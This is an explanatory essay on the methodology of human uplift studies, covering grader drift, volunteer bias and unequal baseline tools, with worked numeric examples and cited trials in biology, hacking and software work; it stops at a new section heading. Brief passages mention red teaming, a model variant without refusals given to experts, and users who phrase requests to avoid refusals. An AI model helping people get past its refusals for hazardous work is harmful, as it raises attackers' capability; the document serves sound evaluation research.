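# Grader drift, unequal tools and volunteer bias in studies of people working with and without AI

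## What these studies compare and how systematic error enters

A human uplift study measures how much access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task. In the usual design, researchers recruit participants and assign them at random to two groups. The AI group works with the system under test and the control group works without it. Both groups may use baseline tools, which means everything other than the tested AI: search engines, software, databases, reference works. Uplift is the AI group's average result minus the control group's. It can be negative, and for that reason Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call the term a misnomer. (An RCT is a randomized controlled trial, the design that medicine uses to test drugs.)

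Researchers run these studies on ordinary work, such as programming and customer service, and on hazardous subjects, chiefly biology, chemistry and cyber operations. In the hazardous fields, they want to know whether a model would make a would-be attacker more capable. Developers and governments use these findings when they decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards.

The studies are expensive, so many are small, and readers tend to notice that weakness first. Recruiting more people would fix part of the problem, but it would not correct for graders whose standards shift over a long session, control participants with poorer search tools, or volunteers who differ from the attackers they stand in for.

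### Uplift studies and red teaming

Red teaming is a looser way of probing a model for danger. Testers, often specialists, try to get harmful output from a system by any means they can think of. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, point out that the exercise ends as soon as harmful material appears. It doesn't test whether a person could act on the material, and red-team reports rarely include a comparison with what motivated people manage using a search engine. Without a control group, a red team can establish that a model will give a dangerous answer, but not how much the answer adds to what was already available.

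An uplift study also differs from a test of the model alone, because people don't always use a model to its full ability. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) with novices who had only the internet. The models working alone often outscored the novices using them. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend adding a third condition, in which the AI does the tasks unaided, so that researchers can tell real collaboration from a person passing on the model's answer.

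### OpenAI's GPT-4 study

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) reports an early trial of this kind. The trial tested GPT-4, which is now several generations old. OpenAI believed it was the largest human evaluation of its type at the time.

The participants were 50 biology experts, all with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each cohort, chosen at random, formed a control group with internet access, and the other half had the internet and GPT-4. The experts in the GPT-4 group used a version of the model that did not refuse hazardous questions, while the students used the standard one. All participants did the same five research tasks in random order, in supervised sessions of up to five hours. Specialists scored each answer from 1 to 10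 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing which group it came from. OpenAI also recorded the time taken and asked participants how hard they had found each task.

The experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points more on accuracy than the experts without it, and the students with GPT-4 averaged 0.25 points more than those without it. Completeness scores were also higher with GPT-4, by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI detected no time savings from access to the model, and innovation scores were low in all groups. None of the differences was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift." It added that, with a sample of 100, it could detect only very large effects.

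OpenAI tested many differences at once, across metrics, tasks and cohorts, and applied a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold for significance stricter in proportion to the number of comparisons. The difference in accuracy was not significant with this correction, but according to a footnote, it would have been if OpenAI had looked only at total accuracy and applied no correction.

### Kinds of validity

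A figure such as 0.88 can mislead in several unrelated ways, which methodologists sort under the heading of validity.

Construct validity concerns whether a study's tasks, tools and scores represent what it is meant to measure. OpenAI's participants wrote answers, and OpenAI noted that having the information is not enough to carry out the work. OpenAI also acknowledged that some of the 0.82-point difference in completeness may reflect how much participants wrote down, since language models produce long, detailed text, while people searching the web don't record every relevant detail they find.

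The measured effect of LLMs can depend heavily on the outcome a study chooses. On computer-based biology tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 novices in a physical laboratory for eight weeks and counted how many completed a core sequence of tasks. In the group with LLMs, 5.2% completed it, compared with 6.6% in the group with only the internet, a difference that chance could easily explain. Both studies compared novices with and without LLMs, but the first measured skill at computer-based tasks and the second measured skill at laboratory work.

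The coding of a single step can also change what a result seems to mean. In the laboratory trial, 56 participants with LLMs had apparently chosen the right materials for one task, yet only 12 went on to complete it, which pointed to a lack of hands-on skill. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the lab notebooks. Many of the 56 had requested several candidates, right and wrong together, and then used wrong ones. Counting what people actually used in their last attempt left 29 who could have succeeded. The 12 successes stayed as they were, but the success rate at the hands-on stage rose from 21% to as much as 41%, and more of the blame moved to the models' advice. (Newer models, the reanalysis found, no longer make several of those mistakes.)

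Internal validity concerns whether access to the AI caused the difference between the study's two groups. External validity concerns whether the result carries over to other people, settings or models. OpenAI found its student cohort more educated and experienced than it had expected, and declined to generalize from them to students at large.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations not yet pilot-tested, adds statistical conclusion validity, which covers whether an effect exists and how precise the estimate of it is. Strength in one type of validity does not make up for weakness in another. A flawless experiment yields what the paper calls "a credible answer to the wrong question" if its outcome is badly chosen.

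### Random error and systematic error

Cochrane, the organization that reviews medical trials, distinguishes random error from systematic error, or bias, by imagining the same study run many times. Random error would make the results differ from run to run, and bias would make their average wrong.

In an invented study, 20 experts are in the AI group and 20 are in the control group, and graders score each expert's work from 0 to 100. With perfect measurement, the control group would average 50 points and the AI group 55, so the true uplift is 5 points. The standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individuals vary around their group's average, is 15 points.

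Chance alone makes this study's result imprecise. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is 15 × √(1/20 + 1/20), or about 4.7 points. If the study were repeated with fresh experts each time, 95 runs in 100 would give an uplift between −4 and 14 points. Fewer than one run in five would detect the true effect at the conventional 5% level. Those runs would overstate the effect, because reaching that level takes a gain of nearly 10 points, about double the true one.

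*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) assumes that most studies in real laboratories will stay too small for ordinary significance tests, and argues for weighing qualitative observation alongside the numbers. There is conflicting advice on how strictly to guard against random error. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a strict threshold for new claims, p < 0.005, because false positives set bad precedents in a young field. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer a lenient threshold, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. For safety decisions, Vaccaro and colleagues seem to be right, but no threshold removes systematic error.

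### How error enters the measured uplift

Each group's recorded average equals its true average plus whatever error has crept into it. Subtract one group from the other and the result is:

**measured uplift = true uplift + (error in AI group − error in control group)**

"Error" here means the difference between a group's average and the average that correct scoring would have given under the conditions the researchers meant to compare. The bias in the estimated effect is the average error under treatment minus the average error under control. Ackerman, Siddique and Stuart (2019), in *Transportability of Outcome Measurement Error Correction*, derive the same expression for trials of diet and exercise, where participants often misreport their own behavior.

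Suppose the graders in the invented study are too harsh and take 4 points off everybody. The groups now average 46 and 51. Both averages are wrong, but the uplift is still 5 because the errors cancel. If the graders are harsh only toward the control group, the averages become 46 and 55, and the measured uplift is 5 + (0 − (−4)) = 9 points. An error that affects one group more than the other is called a differential error. It can also lower the measured uplift. If graders disliked the style of AI-assisted answers and took 6 points off those alone, the measured uplift would be −1, and the AI would appear to do harm.

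More participants don't help, as the table shows for the case in which graders score the control group 4 points too low.

| Participants | Range of 95 runs in 100, no systematic error | Range of 95 runs in 100, control group scored 4 points too low |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | −4.3 to 14.3 | −0.3 to 18.3 |
| 400 | 2.1 to 7.9 | 6.1 to 11.9 |
| 4,000 | 4.1 to 5.9 | 8.1 to 9.9 |

With 40 participants, the biased study's range is wide enough to include the true value of 5. With 400, the range excludes 5, and with 4,000 it is a narrow band around 9. A larger biased study is more misleading because readers are likely to trust a narrow range.

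Errors cancel only if they change both groups' averages by the same number of points and uplift is measured as a difference. A grader who marks every answer down by a tenth takes 5 points from an unassisted average of 50 and 5.5 from an assisted average of 55, so the measured uplift shrinks from 5 to 4.5. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer a ratio, the assisted result divided by the unassisted one, which lets researchers compare tasks with different scales. But if graders took 30 points off everybody, the difference would stay at 5 while the ratio rose from 1.10 to 1.25. Papers also use "uplift" for several other quantities, so readers have to find out which one a paper uses before judging how an error affects it.

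With pass-or-fail outcomes, grading errors that are equally common in both groups can shrink the measured effect. Suppose 30% of the AI group and 20% of the control group deserve to pass, and graders misjudge one answer in ten, in both directions and in both groups. Then 34% and 26% will pass, and a true uplift of 10 percentage points will be measured as 8. *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error* (2018) accepts that error of the same kind in both groups often, though not always, pulls a result toward zero. When the error depends on which group a person belongs to, we can't assume that the true effect is larger than the measured one. The common belief that measurement error only makes a study conservative is then wrong, sometimes badly.

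Researchers also can't detect the problem from the scores alone. A study would record averages of 46 and 55 if the true uplift were 9, but also if the true uplift were 5 and the graders had marked down the control group. Ackerman and colleagues point out that, in general, researchers cannot estimate the error from the trial's own data when they never observe the true outcomes. They need an outside standard that covers both groups, because graders may treat assisted answers differently from unassisted ones.

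### What random assignment does and doesn't balance

The main strength of these studies is random assignment. Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*, explain that it makes groups alike, on average, in every characteristic that could affect the outcome, including those nobody measured. In the invented study, the more talented experts are as likely to be assigned to one group as to the other. With 20 people in each group, talent can still be split unevenly by chance, but this is random error, which a larger sample reduces.

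The guarantee applies only to who is in each group at the moment of assignment. Higgins and colleagues list four other ways bias can enter a randomized trial: departures from the assigned conditions, missing outcomes, the way researchers measure outcomes, and the choice of which results to report. If graders mark the AI group's answers on Monday and the control group's on Friday, any change in their standards over the week becomes part of the measured uplift. If some control participants quietly consult a chatbot and raise their group's average by 3 points, the formula gives a measured uplift of 5 + (0 − 3) = 2 points instead of the true 5. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety tests of AI models, notes that control participants can get the treatment more easily in these studies than in a drug trial, because anyone can use commercial AI tools after hours.

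Volunteer bias is a separate problem because every term in the formula refers to the people who took part. If the 40 experts gain 5 points from the AI, but the target population (the people the study is meant to draw conclusions about, here attackers) would gain 15, the study will report 5 even with perfect grading and identical tools. That figure is correct only for the participants. Random assignment doesn't solve this, because it divides the volunteers fairly between two groups but doesn't affect who volunteered.

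### What practitioners report

Published accounts of uplift studies often leave out how the work went, so Paskov and colleagues, a team led from the research institute RAND, interviewed people who had run or were running such studies. They approached 53 people and interviewed 16 in July and August 2025. Two readers independently coded each transcript for recurring themes.

The conversations covered 16 studies, 15 of them randomized. Six dealt with biology, and seven aimed at least partly to estimate the worst an attacker could do with AI. Sample sizes ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. OpenAI's study, with 100 participants, was typical in size, and the invented study, with 40, would be small but not extreme. Three of the 16 studies were unlikely ever to be published, for proprietary or security reasons.

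Paskov and colleagues sorted the difficulties into nine groups. At the design stage, interviewees worried about whether tasks resembled the real activity and which tools a control group should have now that AI is built into many everyday ones. During the study, a provider might update the model without notice, control participants might get hold of AI, and participants' expectations might affect their work, since they know whether they are using a chatbot. People also differ in how well they use AI, and that skill keeps changing. After the study, the difficulties were applying a result to later models and working with thin documentation. One interviewee, trying to make sense of the studies that developers summarize, asked, "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?"

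The team considered only the silent updating of models to be unique to language models. The other problems have precedents in older trials, but for several of them, including contamination, the standard remedies are no longer enough. Inconsistent grading does not have its own heading among the nine. Practitioners may have it under control, but interviews are better at finding problems that people noticed than ones that affected their scores unnoticed. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* treats inconsistent grading as a live risk and tells researchers to monitor graders for drift.

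The interview sample is itself subject to volunteer bias. Fourteen of the 16 interviewees worked at institutions in the United States, and only one worked for an AI company, despite repeated attempts to reach others. The studies they described had mostly recruited participants through partner organizations, social media or direct approaches. Paskov and colleagues observe that research on malicious actors cannot recruit the people of greatest interest and has to use students, professionals or domain experts as stand-ins.

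## Recruiting participants who resemble the people in question

Three kinds of selection determine who ends up in each group of an uplift study. First, only some people hear about the study, and only some of those volunteer. Researchers then vet the volunteers and turn some away. Finally, if the researchers don't assign participants to groups, the participants choose for themselves whether to work with AI.

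Random assignment solves only the problem of people choosing their own group. Suppose half of the 40 experts in the invented study would score 60 points without AI and half would score 40, and AI would add 5 points to anyone's score. If the stronger experts all chose AI and the weaker ones all went without it, the groups would average 65 and 40, and the measured uplift would be 25 points. With random assignment, it would be 5 on average. But random assignment happens after volunteering and vetting, so it can't change who is missing from both groups.

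### How the mix of volunteers changes the uplift

Volunteers bias the uplift only if they differ from the target population in something that changes how much AI helps them. If they are better biologists and would score 10 points higher with or without AI, the extra 10 points cancel out when the score without AI is subtracted from the score with it.

People's experience with AI may affect both whether they volunteer and how much they gain from using it. Suppose heavy AI users gain 8 points from the system under test and light users gain 2. If the target population is half heavy users and half light users, its average uplift is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5 points. An advertisement for a study of AI may appeal mostly to enthusiasts. If 80% of the volunteers are heavy users, the measured uplift will be 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8 points. But enthusiasts may also stay away because they could be assigned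 to the control group and have to work without AI. If only 20% of the volunteers are heavy users, the measured uplift will be 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2 points. The scores alone won't show whether volunteer bias has raised or lowered the result.

Researchers who know each participant's AI use can reweight the sample to match the target population. They group participants by AI use and weight each one by the group's share of the target population divided by its share of the sample, so that underrepresented groups count for more.

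| Heavy users among volunteers | Measured uplift | Weight of each heavy user | Weight of each light user | Reweighted uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.8 | 0.625 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 50% | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 20% | 3.2 | 2.5 | 0.625 | 5 |
| 0% | 2 | none possible | none possible | unknown |

Reweighting makes the result less precise. With 32 heavy users and 8 light users, half of the reweighted result depends on eight people. The standard error rises from 4.7 points to 5.9, about the same as in an unweighted study of 26 people.

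Reweighting can't correct for a type of person who is absent from the sample. If no heavy users volunteer, the study has no information about their gain. On a scale from 0 to 100, heavy users who average 50 without AI could gain or lose up to 50 points with it, so the population's uplift could be anything from −24 to 26.

Reweighting also fails when nobody measured the trait that matters. Suppose half of the heavy users would gain 12 points and the other half would gain 4, and only the second half are willing to risk working without AI. If the heavy users who join make up 20% of the sample, the measured uplift is 2.4 points. Reweighting by AI use can raise it only to 3, because the heavy users who joined gain less than the ones who refused.

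Nobody has a census of would-be attackers, so researchers also have to estimate what share of them are heavy users. In this example, the uplift is 2 + 6*h* points, where *h* is that share, so it could be anywhere between 2 and 8 points. If researchers can't defend one value of *h*, they can publish the gain for each type of user separately and let readers apply their own estimate of *h*.

### Why attackers can't take part

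People who plan attacks have good reason to avoid a monitored experiment, and researchers have even stronger reason to exclude them, because taking part could teach them something dangerous. OpenAI, for example, required every participant in its GPT-4 study to be a US citizen or permanent resident, pass a criminal background check and sign a confidentiality agreement. The experts, some of whom used the model that did not refuse hazardous questions, worked at a secure site without their phones. OpenAI also limited the number of participants because each run of such a study exposes a new group of people to dangerous information.

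These precautions are reasonable, but they exclude some of the people the study is about, such as foreign nationals living abroad and anyone with a criminal record. Advertising more widely won't bring them in, and reweighting can't correct for a group that has no one in the sample.

Among the usual stand-ins, students represent people with little training, and working scientists or security professionals represent people with a lot of it, such as an insider at a laboratory. What they share with an attacker is knowledge and technical skill. Paskov and colleagues warn that their motives, incentives and constraints are different. A student who earns a fee for an afternoon's work may give up on a problem that a determined attacker would work on for months. OpenAI noted that real attackers would not face its five-hour limit, and that groups have carried out some past attacks, whereas its participants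 worked alone. (The time limit itself did little harm, since only two of the 100 participants failed to finish.)

Even the intended stand-ins can be difficult to recruit. OpenAI's student cohort was more educated than planned, with a median age of 25. OpenAI blamed the way it had found participants and planned a different approach for the next study. The entry requirement of at least one university biology course may have contributed, since a minimum doesn't exclude people who know too much. Cost is another obstacle. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues had used law students to study AI in legal work because practicing lawyers' time was too expensive.

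### Meta's employee volunteers

Companies often recruit participants from their own staff. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Meta's model Llama 3 405B made people better at hacking. The participants were 62 Meta employees who had volunteered. Half were experts in offensive security (attacking systems to find their weaknesses), and half had technical backgrounds but no security expertise.

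Each volunteer had an hour to attack a practice system using search engines but no LLM. They then had another hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty, and were encouraged to use Llama. Wan and colleagues counted how many phases of the attack each person completed and how long each phase took. With the model, the novices completed 22% more phases and saved about nine minutes per phase. The experts completed 6% fewer phases and saved less than two minutes per phase. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no novice finished every phase of either challenge.

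Everybody in this study worked both with and without AI, so nobody chose between the two. But they all worked without AI first, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that people may have used in the second hour what they had learned in the first. If practice alone raised scores by 3 points in the invented study, this design would turn a true uplift of 5 into a measured uplift of 8. The researchers could have separated practice from uplift by having a random half of the volunteers start with the AI.

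Other problems could have lowered the result. Some sessions ran late and cut into the volunteers' scheduled meetings, which added time pressure to the hour with AI, and some people hesitated to interrupt the model's long answers because they wanted observers to have the complete output. Whatever the net effect, technical staff at a large software company are probably quicker with unfamiliar computer systems than most beginners elsewhere. The results from Meta's "novices" are therefore some evidence about engineers who are new to hacking, but much weaker evidence about people who are new to computing.

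### Developers who won't work without AI

The research organization METR has seen AI enthusiasts stay away from a study, as in the invented example. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial comparing work with and without AI. Sixteen developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although they believed afterward that it had made them 20% faster.

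METR found these developers through professional contacts, two Reddit communities and the GitHub profiles of people who contributed to popular projects. Fifty-one filled in an interest form. METR narrowed them down to about 20 with substantial experience on their projects, and several of those left early for unrelated reasons. METR paid $150 an hour. It told applicants in the advertisement that they would have to do some of their tasks without AI. Becker and colleagues noted that developers who rely heavily on AI may have been less likely to join, but could not tell how much this affected the result.

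In August 2025 METR began a larger trial with newer AI tools. It had 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. Six months later, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported that the results were unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if it meant working without AI.

The developers who did join proposed their own tasks, and METR then assigned each one to be done with or without AI. In surveys, 30% to 50% of them said they were holding some tasks back because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Because the trial randomized tasks rather than people, choosing the tasks acted as a second round of recruitment, which tended to exclude the ones developers expected AI to help with most.

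The developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The returning developers' change, from 19% slower to 18% faster, does not reliably measure how much AI improved in a year, because only 10 of the original 16 came back, the pay had fallen to $50 an hour, and many of the most suitable tasks were missing. METR thinks developers were probably getting more from AI by early 2026, but it considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

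METR also thinks its estimates are probably too low, because they leave out the people and tasks with the highest expected gains. That is plausible, but expectations can be wrong. In the first trial, developers expected AI to save them time, and it slowed them down. The people who refuse to work without AI may be the ones it helps most, or they may only believe they are, and researchers can't tell which from a study those people don't join.

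METR considered assigning each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. Developers could then no longer hold back tasks for fear of having to do them without AI, but even more might refuse to join, since they would risk losing AI for the whole study. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot from November that avoided both problems by giving everyone AI and the same task. Participants had eight hours to make a piece of software run faster, and were randomly assigned Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as people using Opus 4.6 got in eight. But the pilot only compared a newer model with an older one, so it didn't measure how much either adds to a person's unaided work.

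### The NeuroGrid hacking contest

Contests attract far more people than most experiments, which makes them a tempting source of evidence. In November 2025 the training company Hack The Box held NeuroGrid, a "capture the flag" contest in which teams solve security puzzles to uncover hidden strings of text. The company's March 2026 report, *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, compares 958 human-only teams with 120 teams using AI agents on the same 36 challenges. The AI-assisted teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human-only ones. Hack The Box calls the contest the largest controlled comparison of its kind.

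Both sides of the comparison faced the same challenges, but apparently nothing controlled who competed on each side. The report does not mention random assignment, and entrants' accounts suggest that people chose their side. 0ca (2025), in *Neurogrid CTF*, describes entering an AI-only competition that offered $50,000 in AI credits to the top three teams, and mentions a separate human-only version. The player diemoeve (*Neurogrid CTF*) competed alone in the human-only version and finished in its top four.

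The two events probably drew different people. A team in the AI event had to connect its agent to the contest through a technical standard called the Model Context Protocol. 0ca already had an automated hacking tool and adapted it to do this. A curious person could more easily sign up for the human-only event, try one puzzle and leave. Of the 958 human-only teams, 517 solved nothing, compared with 33 of the 120 AI-assisted teams.

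The AI-assisted teams' advantage shrinks as the comparison narrows to the best teams on each side, from 3.2 times across all teams to 2.84 in the top quarter, 2.3 in the top tenth and 1.69 in the top twentieth. Hack The Box concludes that AI helps weaker players most. The same pattern would appear if the human-only event had attracted more casual players, who drop out of the comparison as it narrows. Both explanations may be partly true. Comparing only the top teams doesn't separate them, because a team's rank depends partly on how much its AI helped.

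Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (August 2026) calls NeuroGrid a cleaner test than comparisons between contests from different years, in which the puzzles, tools and entrants all change. It was cleaner because both sides had the same puzzles, but 3.2 is still the difference between two self-selected groups, and it includes an unknown amount of uplift. An organizer could do much better by asking which teams would compete on either side and randomly assigning those teams. The result would still apply only to people who enter hacking contests and don't mind which side they are on.

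### Deciding whom the study is about

The first safeguard is to agree on a written description of the target population before advertising the study. It should cover people's training, their experience with AI, and the time and resources they could devote to the task. Without it, researchers can decide after recruiting that the volunteers they got match the population they meant to study.

Researchers should also specify when the people in question would be using AI. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that safety studies often confuse how well people use AI now with how well they will use it a few years after a model's release. To study current use, researchers should recruit people with today's mix of AI skills. To study later use, they would do better to recruit people who are already very good with AI, or to train participants first. OpenAI gave its participants some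 training in how to get better answers from a model and what mistakes to expect.

Some researchers recruit a narrow group of experts. Similar people produce similar scores, so a small study can detect smaller effects. If a narrower sample reduced the standard deviation in the invented study from 15 points to 10, the standard error would fall from 4.7 points to 3.2. Getting the same precision from the original, more varied group would take 90 people instead of 40. Paskov and colleagues found that researchers also choose such samples because fewer participants drop out, and in a hazardous subject, a smaller study exposes fewer people to dangerous material. The threat being studied can also justify recruiting experts, because if only highly trained people could carry out a certain attack, the average member of the public is irrelevant to the risk.

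Expertise can change how much AI helps. The developers in METR's first trial had worked on their projects for five years on average, and there was moderate evidence that AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best. Several found it useful for unfamiliar work. Becker and colleagues cautioned that their result is consistent with large speedups for people working on small new projects or in code they don't know.

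Researchers also can't assume that experts' gains set an upper limit for everyone else's. OpenAI's experts gained more than its students, but the experts also had a more compliant model. At Meta, the novices seemed to benefit instead. None of these differences was statistically significant, so they don't show which group gains more. But they also don't support treating a small effect among experts as evidence that beginners would gain little.

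A narrow sample makes sense when the threat is equally narrow and the researchers state that limit in their published conclusion. When a decision concerns both beginners and experts, it is better to recruit both and randomize within each group, as OpenAI did, even though each group is then smaller and its result less precise.

### Finding people, recording refusals and setting pay

Different recruitment channels reach different kinds of people. The professional contacts of an organization that studies AI, for instance, may be more interested in AI than their colleagues are. Using several channels makes a study less dependent on the peculiarities of any one. Researchers can also record which channel each participant came from and check whether the uplift differs by channel, though in a small study only a very large difference would be distinguishable from chance.

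Records of the people who decline are at least as useful. Suppose the researchers in the invented study invite 100 people who mirror the target population, 50 heavy AI users and 50 light ones, and ask about their AI use in the invitation. Eight heavy users and 32 light users agree to take part. The researchers could see from the 40 participants alone that 20% are heavy users, but not whether that was unusual. With the full list, they can see that 16% of heavy users accepted, compared with 64% of light users. They can then weight each participant by one divided by their type's acceptance rate, so that each heavy user represents 6.25 invited people and each light user about 1.56. The two types count equally again, and the estimate returns from 3.2 to 5.

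That calculation still assumes that heavy users who accept gain as much as those who refuse. Researchers can look for signs that this is wrong by asking people why they declined. METR learned from its surveys and conversations that developers were not taking part because of the no-AI condition. If it had recorded only the completed tasks, it might have taken the modest speedup among new recruits as an accurate measure of AI's effect.

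Higher pay can persuade reluctant people to join. METR believes cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made selection bias worse, although it attributes most of the problem to developers' rising expectations of AI. It is now considering shorter, more intensive experiments that might pay more. People are more likely to accept a few well-paid hours without AI than weeks without it.

The form of payment also matters. METR paid developers by the hour in its first trial because a bonus for each finished task could have tempted them to split up their work or lower their standards. A bonus paid only to the control group would attract some people who dread being assigned to it, but it would also give the two groups different incentives, so the measured uplift would include the effect of the money.

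### Measuring skill with AI before assignment

The evidence is mixed on whether people who are good at using AI gain more from it. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) studied 41 volunteers out of the 95 entrants in a 24-hour hacking contest at a university. Before the contest, the researchers asked the volunteers about their knowledge of security and how many security challenges they had solved with AI. Everyone then had access to the same AI assistant.

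Among people with little security knowledge but a lot of experience with AI, 64% achieved intermediate or high scores. Of those with little of either, 85% solved at most one challenge. Volunteers with more AI experience succeeded in 62% of the tasks they took to the assistant, compared with 27% for the less experienced. People new to using AI for security work accounted for 91% of the assistant's refusals. In a study of misuse, this could make a model seem safer than it would be with someone who knew how to phrase a request.

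Tang and colleagues had no control group, however, so they measured scores rather than uplift. Someone who has solved a dozen security challenges with AI may have more talent for solving them. OpenAI could compare its groups and found no effect of previous LLM use on accuracy, even though about half of its students used LLMs every day and very few of its experts did. But its subgroups were too small to rule out an effect. In METR's first trial, AI slowed developers by about the same amount whether or not they already knew the main coding tool. None of these studies is large enough to settle the question, and frequent use isn't the same as skill. A short practical test, with the same harmless problem for everyone, would measure skill more directly than a questionnaire.

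Researchers should give the test before assigning participants to groups. By the end of the study, the AI group will have had hours of practice that the control group lacked, so the scores will no longer show how participants would have done when they arrived.

An early measurement also lets researchers use stratified assignment, which means sorting participants by AI skill and randomizing separately within each level. Suppose the invented study has 8 heavy users and 32 light users. If the researchers ignore AI use and divide the 40 people evenly at random, there is nearly a one-in-four chance that at least six heavy users will land in the same group. If heavy users also score 10 points higher than light users when neither uses AI, a split of six in the AI group and two in the control group puts the AI group 2 points ahead before the AI has any effect. Stratified assignment always puts four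 heavy users in each group.

Stratification guarantees that both groups include heavy users, which the researchers need to estimate what heavy users gain. It does not make the sample more representative, so with 20% heavy users, the average uplift is still 3.2 points until the researchers reweight it.

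## Giving both groups the same tools apart from the AI

Random assignment determines who gets the AI but not what else people can use, and a control participant with good software may outscore an AI user without it. To measure what the AI adds, researchers need to give both groups the same baseline tools. They also have to decide which tools to provide, because an AI system may add a lot to a web search but little to a professional's usual software.

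### How toolsets come to differ

Experts use different tools. One biologist has paid analysis software and a university login that opens subscription journals, while another has neither. A security tester may own a collection of scripts that took years to write. If participants work on their own computers, they bring all of these differences into the study.

Sites also differ in computer speed and library subscriptions. This does little harm if every site has people from both groups. But if the AI group works at one site and the control group at another, the measured uplift includes the effect of these differences.

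Control participants may also get AI without looking for it, because search engines now put AI-written answers above the links. Zhang and colleagues had their control participants search through Google's "Web" tab, which leaves those answers out, and Hong and colleagues blocked the answers with firewalls. Both methods keep AI from the control participants but leave them with an older kind of search than most people now use.

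Some people in the AI group may have a better model than others, or the same model with fewer refusals. The AI group can also lose a tool when it gains the AI. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), the AI group had ChatGPT but no search engine, and the control group had Google with its AI features turned off. The researchers wanted a clear line between searching the web and talking to a chatbot, and accepted that this differs from students' ordinary experience. Their design compares ChatGPT with Google, so it doesn't show what ChatGPT adds for someone who also has Google, which a study of attackers would need to measure. In the invented study, both groups have a search engine. If losing it lowered the AI group's score by 3 points, the measured uplift would fall from 5 points to 2.

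### Imbalance and overlap

Suppose a piece of specialist software adds 6 points to the score of anyone who owns it. In the invented study, 10 of the 20 control participants own it, but only 5 of the 20 people in the AI group do. The software raises the control group's average by 0.5 × 6 = 3 points, to 53, and the AI group's by 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 points, to 56.5. The AI adds 5 points to the score of everyone who has it, but the measured uplift is only 3.5 points because more of the control group own the software.

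An imbalance like this can arise by chance. If 15 of the 40 participants own the software and researchers divide the 40 evenly at random, one group will get at least 10 of the owners nearly one time in five. A larger sample makes lopsided splits rarer if chance is the only cause. But control participants who are disappointed to be working without AI might get the software while people in the AI group don't bother, and a larger sample wouldn't correct that imbalance.

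Researchers who know who owned the software before assignment can correct for the imbalance. Among owners, the AI group averages 61 and the control group 56. Among the rest, the averages are 55 and 50. The difference is 5 points both times. The correction is less reliable when people acquire the software after assignment, because those who go to that trouble may be more determined than others.

Now suppose that half of each group owns the software, but it does some of the same work as the AI, so it adds 6 points for people without AI and only 2 points for people with AI. The control group averages 53 and the AI group averages 55 + 0.5 × 2 = 56, so the measured uplift is 3 points.

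Here the groups are equally equipped, so there is no imbalance to correct. The AI raises scores by 5 points for people without the software and by 1 point for people with it. The study averages these two effects, so if *s* is the share of people who own the software, the uplift is 5 − 4*s* points.

| Who owns the software | What it adds | Control average | AI group average | Measured uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
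| Nobody | – | 50 | 55 | 5 |
| Half the control group, a quarter of the AI group | 6 points for everyone | 53 | 56.5 | 3.5 |
| Half of each group | 6 points without AI, 2 with it | 53 | 56 | 3 |
| Everybody | 6 points without AI, 2 with it | 56 | 57 | 1 |

If half of the target population owns the software, 3 is the right answer, and changing it to 5 would add an error. If hardly anyone in the target population owns it, 5 is closer. Researchers can't tell overlap from imbalance using the group averages alone. They also need to know who had the tool and how much it helped in each group.

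In the study by Zhang and colleagues, material given to both groups may have overlapped with the help the AI could give. Novices did better with LLMs than without on seven of eight sets of tasks. The exception was a long virology exercise, on which people with LLMs averaged 0.534 and people without them averaged 0.582. Everyone doing that exercise had received the published paper on which it was based. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this turned a literature search into a reading test, which left less for the AI to contribute. The explanation is plausible, but only about 15 people did the exercise, and none did it without the paper. Withholding the paper from a random half of each group would have tested the explanation.

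### Choosing what the control group works with

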